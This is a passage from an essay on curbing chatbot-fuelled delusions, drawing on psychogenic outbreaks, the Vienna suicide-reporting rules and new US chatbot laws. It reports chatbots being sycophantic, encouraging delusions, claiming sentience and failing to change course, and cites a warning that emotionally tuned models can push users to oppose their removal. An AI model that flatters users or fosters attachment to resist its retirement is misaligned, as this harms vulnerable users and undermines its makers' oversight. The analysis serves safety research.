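Guides to managing outbreaks generally tell doctors to check quickly for a dangerous cause, then explain that the illness is psychological. *Chronic mass psychogenic illness among women in Derashe Woreda*, a study from southern Ethiopia, advises doctors to be authoritative and avoid extensive testing, because more tests strengthen patients' belief in a poison. This is hard in practice. In a school outbreak described in *Mass Psychogenic Illness: Demography and Symptom Profile of an Episode*, 82.8% of the guardians suspected poison in a cake. The doctors thought the illness was clearly psychogenic, but they ran tests because the parents were so anxious. In Tennessee, the outbreak subsided after officials announced normal test results, though they never named a psychological cause.

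All this advice comes from experience, and many outbreaks end soon whatever anyone does. Running a short round of relevant tests and publishing the results seems better than relying on a firm explanation alone, which helps only if it is right.

A chatbot could pass on those results. A student who asks about gas at her school could learn what investigators have tested for, when they took the samples and what they don't yet know. Chatbots picked up bixonimania within weeks, so they could presumably find an official statement too, if officials had published one. Nobody seems to have tried this during a psychogenic outbreak. Chatbots would also depend on officials, whose explanations in Iran kept changing.

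When a chatbot is the suspected cause, its maker has to investigate. OpenAI did this fairly well in the spring of 2025, when it explained within about a week how training had made GPT-4o more sycophantic. But it published the explanation in a blog post, which doesn't reach most of the people a model has flattered.

### Separation from the trigger

Separation is the traditional treatment for folie à deux, but it has a mixed record elsewhere. The McMinnville school closed, but a second wave began soon after it reopened. Hanover patients who cut down on social media improved only slightly more than those who increased their use.

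With a chatbot, the simplest form of separation is to end a long conversation and start a new one. This might help because a model that would question a strange idea at the start of a conversation may go along with it after many messages of agreement. *Protecting the well-being of our users*, published by Anthropic in December 2025, reports that the company's newest models scored 70–85% lower than an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.1, for sycophancy and encouraging delusions. But when Anthropic had the new models continue real conversations in which older versions of Claude had already been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 37% of the time.

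A new conversation is less of a break if the chatbot keeps its memory of the old one. California's Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, will turn this memory off for children by default. It will also limit them to one hour at a time and two hours a day, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Parents can change these settings. The daily limit applies to each company separately, so a child who reaches it on one company's chatbot can switch to another's.

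Limiting a chatbot's memory can also be dangerous. New York's new law for under-18s forbids a chatbot to use personal information, including anything about the child's health, from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) makes no exception for safety, so a chatbot told about suicidal thoughts on Monday apparently couldn't take them into account on Tuesday. California's approach seems wiser because its definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe.

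### The retirement of GPT-4o

Withdrawing a model separates all its users from it at once. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after an outcry. On 29 January 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. But 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users could still be several hundred thousand people. The percentage would also understate the model's popularity if the total included free users, who could no longer choose it.

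People protested the removal of GPT-4o under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some had built the model into their work and many thought of it as a companion. Losing the choice made them angrier and turned their complaints into a protest about fairness. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by theme. About 30% were about people's experiences with the model or their trust in OpenAI, and others were about practical matters such as the notice period. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal.

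The grief was real, but it doesn't follow that OpenAI should have kept the model. Posts about spiralism fell sharply after the retirement, though partly because GPT-4o was no longer writing them. The separation was also incomplete, since some users had saved their personas to revive on other chatbots, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that developers could still build GPT-4o into their own products. There seem to be no figures on whether anyone's delusions eased. Longer notice would probably have made people less angry, but it would also have given them more time to copy a persona.

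OpenAI says that it also responded to the backlash by improving the personality of two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust how warm ChatGPT is. Warmer settings might bring back some of the old problem. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which training chatbots to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and endorse users' mistakes. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warmer style made no difference to people's judgements. OpenAI could check by running its sycophancy tests at every warmth setting.

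### Restrained reporting

Vienna's underground railway opened in 1978. By the mid-1980s a growing number of people were killing themselves on it, and newspapers covered the deaths dramatically. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines asking journalists to leave out details of the method, keep the story off the front page, avoid simple or romantic explanations, and mention where to find help.

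The psychiatrists Elmar Etzersdorfer and Gernot Sonneck reported in 1998 that the coverage changed markedly. Suicides and attempts on the underground fell by more than 80% from the first half of 1987 to the second, and stayed fairly low. Some fall was likely anyway, because the campaign began when the numbers were unusually high. But in 2007 Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck analysed suicides across Austria and estimated that there were about 81 fewer a year after the guidelines, with a likely range of 13 to 149. The evidence for the guidelines is better than for any other measure discussed here, although deaths are much easier to count than beliefs.

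Some studies of psychogenic illness make similar recommendations. *Mass Psychogenic Illness in Haraza Elementary School, Erop District, Tigray, Northern Ethiopia* blames exaggerated rumours of a new disease on a lack of knowledge among residents and health workers, and proposes workshops for the media. *A case report of mass conversion disorder* describes an outbreak at a school in Nepal that seems to have been triggered by a story about the murder of a girl nearby. A newspaper that repeated the story in detail could have spread it to other schools.

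Reporters who cover AI delusions could adapt the Vienna rules. Printing a spiralist seed in full is a little like describing a method of suicide, because both give readers instructions they could follow. Reporters could also give more space to how users recovered. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found in 2010 that stories about people who had coped with a suicidal crisis were associated with fewer suicides afterwards.

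Chatbots could show the same restraint when someone asks about a rumoured illness, by describing the warning signs of a real emergency without listing every symptom other people have reported. This might prevent some nocebo effects, but nobody has tested it.

Restraint in reporting has a drawback, because news coverage probably helped some families recognise what was happening to a relative. A government that wanted to hide a real poisoning would also ask for restraint. The Austrian guidelines asked newspapers to change how they reported the deaths, not to hide them.

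### Neutral questions

The ritual abuse cases led psychologists to develop interview protocols for children. The best known comes from the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development. The interviewer first tells the child that "I don't know" is a good answer and that the child should correct any mistakes. The interviewer then asks open questions, such as "Tell me everything that happened", and leaves specific ones as late as possible. In a 2007 review, Michael Lamb and colleagues found that interviewers who followed the protocol asked at least three times as many open questions as other interviewers, and about half as many suggestive or multiple-choice ones.

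A chatbot could follow similar rules with a student who thinks there is gas in her school:

| Rule for interviewers | Equivalent for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Ask open questions first | Ask what she noticed, not whether it smelled like petrol |
| Don't say what other witnesses reported | Don't add symptoms that other students have described |
| Don't reward the expected answer | Don't call her suspicion perceptive |
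| Accept "I don't know" | Admit that it can't tell whether there is gas |

If there might be gas, a chatbot should advise people to leave the building before asking any of these questions. It also shouldn't stay neutral when the facts are well established. Much of the benefit in the conspiracy experiments came from telling people something they didn't know, which a chatbot that only asked how they felt about aircraft trails would not have done. Open questions are most useful for matters a chatbot can't check, such as a childhood memory or a colleague's motives.

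No experiment seems to have compared a chatbot that follows an interview protocol with an ordinary one over a long conversation. Human interviewers tend to return to old habits when supervisors stop reviewing their work, so a developer would have to repeat the test after every update.

The new laws may interfere with these safeguards. New York will forbid chatbots to ask minors unprompted questions about their emotions, which might rule out asking a frightened teenager how she was feeling before the smell appeared. Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from trying to diagnose children. That should make a chatbot less likely to agree that a teenager has Tourette syndrome, but a cautious company might also stop it from explaining that a sudden onset is unusual and worth mentioning to a doctor.

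### People outside the conversation

A person with a shared delusion may need someone else to talk to, as well as separation from whoever shares it. The boy who repeated his mother's paranoid beliefs had few other people to compare them with. The simulated user in the model by Chandra and colleagues had nobody, which is one reason her beliefs could end up so far from the truth.

A chatbot could ask whether the user has told anyone about a discovery, and what that person thought. It could suggest showing a theory of physics to a physicist before quitting a job. Both states' new laws for minors include weak versions of this safeguard. New York bans messages that encourage children to isolate themselves or keep the chatbot secret, and California requires companies to try to ensure that chatbots don't discourage children from talking to a suitable adult. Adam's Law also requires companies to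 give other people a way to report a danger, though only for risks to children. A teacher could use it after noticing that several pupils had the same strange belief.

Contact with other people doesn't always help. Patients in the ritual abuse cases heard one another's stories in support groups, and spiralists found friends who confirmed what their chatbots had told them. The outsider needs to be someone who doesn't share the belief and whom the user won't dismiss as an enemy. Ridicule from a relative might send the user back to the chatbot. There is little evidence about which approach works, but suggesting that the user call a friend takes almost no effort.

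### Tests before release

OpenAI released its sycophantic update partly because none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. In the usual test, the user objects to a correct answer to a factual question, and testers count how often the model changes its answer. This test is easy to run, but a delusional spiral takes much longer and has no set of correct answers to score against. Dohnány and colleagues point out that real conversations can last for days, whereas tests before release often use short simulated ones. They also worry that models may respond unpredictably to the disordered language of some people with psychosis or mania, because it differs so much from the text used in training and testing.

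One longer test is Spiral-Bench, which Samuel Paech developed in 2025. One model plays a suggestible user for 20 rounds while another scores the chatbot's replies. Moore and colleagues, who include Paech, have published the software they used to label chat logs, so developers could apply it to their own. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) reports that Moore's team wants companies to test every model for its tendency to encourage spirals.

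OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve ChatGPT's responses to distressed users. In difficult test conversations about psychosis or mania, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. In its published instructions for Claude, Anthropic tells it not to reinforce beliefs that may be symptoms of mania or psychosis, and to share its concerns openly. Outside researchers have also found improvements on related problems. GPT-5.2 usually refused to argue for conspiracy theories, and in 2026 Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted a made-up disease, though it sometimes accepted a plausible but wrong diagnosis when the patient insisted.

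### Gradual release and rollback

A company can also release an update to a few users first and compare them with everyone else. If OpenAI had given the April 2025 update to 1% of its 500 million weekly users, five million people would have received it. At the weekly rate of 0.07% that OpenAI later reported, about 3,500 of them would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania in any week. Chance would typically move that number by about 60 (the square root of 3,500), so a rise of 5%, or 175 people, would have stood out. The detection software would make similar mistakes in both groups.

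A week-long trial would miss delusions that take months to develop, and five million people would have been part of an experiment they hadn't agreed to. After the April update, OpenAI said it would let volunteers try some new models early and would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a launch. Volunteers have agreed to take part, but people who enjoy trying new models may not be typical users.

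Rolling back a model has a better record. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. But rollback works only if the company still has a safer version, and it doesn't change what users already believe.

### Looking for the same belief in many conversations

A doctor in one town may see a single patient who believes in the Spiral, while the chatbot's maker could see thousands of such users. The company could look for unusual themes that suddenly become common among users with no obvious connection. Anthropic has described a tool called Clio that could help. In Clio, a model summarises conversations without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and staff see only groups above a minimum size. Spiralism, with perhaps 10,000 cases, might well have shown up in such a system in the spring of 2025.

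The minimum size protects privacy but hides small outbreaks. If a theme had to appear among 1,000 users, the company would miss a scare in McMinnville even if half the school's 1,825 students asked about it. With a much lower minimum, staff might be able to identify some users.

Moore and colleagues also suggest filters that flag individual conversations, but acknowledge that privacy concerns could prevent their use. Dohnány and colleagues note that existing filters mostly catch obvious dangers, such as talk of suicide, and are poor at detecting a belief that grows gradually. To detect one, a filter would need to track a person's private thoughts over weeks. A government could demand the results, and people who knew this might stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

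### Warnings to users

There is little reason to expect much from the usual warnings, although they are easy to add. Spiralists already knew that they were talking to a machine. In simulations, users who knew about sycophancy spiralled less often, but some still did. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that a chatbot would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

A warning might work better if it gave the user something to do. After several hours on one subject, the chatbot could say that it tends to agree with people, and suggest that the user describe the idea in a new conversation as if it were somebody else's. The user might then see the chatbot criticise a theory it had praised earlier. Lopez found that spiralists who gave up their beliefs had most often caught the chatbot in a blatant lie, so a visible contradiction might have a similar effect, though researchers have yet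 to test this.

### The law in late 2026

American states have done most of the regulating. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), they asked for safety tests, recall procedures and clear warnings, with commitments by 16 January 2026. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) adds that they wanted staff training and written policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs. The letter created no new duties, but the attorneys general argued that existing laws might apply, such as those against giving mental health advice without a licence.

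Many states, including Colorado, now have laws on chatbots. The table shows two each from New York and California:

| Law | Main rules relevant to delusions | Protects | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Notice at the start and every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human; suicide protocol | All users | In force |
| California, SB 243 | Notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human; suicide protocol | All users | In force |
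| New York, 2026 | No flattery or sycophancy; no claims to be alive; no encouragement of secrecy | Under-18s | 1 January 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law | Memory off by default; no claims of sentience; no excessive flattery; risk assessments and audits | Under-18s | Mostly 1 July 2027 |

The two earlier laws do little about delusions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) never mentions them, and a reminder that the chatbot isn't human doesn't contradict the belief that it is a conscious machine. The newer laws address delusions much more directly by banning flattery and claims of sentience, both of which were common in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied.

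In *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), two lawyers conclude that California's definition of companion chatbots probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps that people use for company. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

However, most of the people in the clinical reports were adults. Under both new laws, an adult whose age the company hasn't checked should get many of the same protections, but an adult who proves their age can lose them. Adam's Law also requires companies to assess severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child". An assessment based on the typical child could miss a danger that affects one vulnerable user in thousands.

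New York's ban on sycophancy will be difficult to enforce because the law doesn't define the word. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes policy analyst Justine Gluck, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Praising a child's mediocre poem might count as sycophancy, though confirming a correct answer shouldn't. Because penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, companies may make their chatbots colder than necessary.

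Courts may decide some of these questions first. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging among other things that ChatGPT is too agreeable and can reinforce delusional thinking. The company pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

### Real poisonings, unusual religions and justified suspicion

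Each of these safeguards could harm someone whose strange claim is true. In 2014 residents of Flint, Michigan, began to complain about their tap water after the city changed its supply. Officials insisted for more than a year that the water was safe, but it contained dangerous amounts of lead. A monitoring system would have found many people in one city with the same suspicion, as it would in a mass delusion. A sudden cluster of suspicions is therefore a reason to test the water. A company that had its chatbot reassure everyone instead could have made things worse in Flint.

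Religious beliefs pose a different problem because they can't be tested the way a water supply can. Members of charismatic churches may say that God speaks to them, and a filter for messages from unseen beings would flag many of them. The Ethiopian study recommends telling families that the illness has nothing to do with demonic possession, which could put a doctor in conflict with the families' faith. Pierre's approach to delusion is more useful here than a list of suspicious beliefs. A chatbot could look for signs that the user has stopped sleeping, given up work or begun to plan something dangerous, without judging the user's religious beliefs.

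Some people who think they are being followed are right. A woman whose former partner has put a tracking app on her phone may sound like a patient with paranoia, and a chatbot trained too heavily against delusions might tell her to see a psychiatrist. It could instead explain how to check the phone and put her in touch with a domestic violence service, without claiming to know whether the app is there. The same approach works for a suspected gas leak. A student who smells what might be gas should go outside and tell someone who can test the air, whatever the cause.
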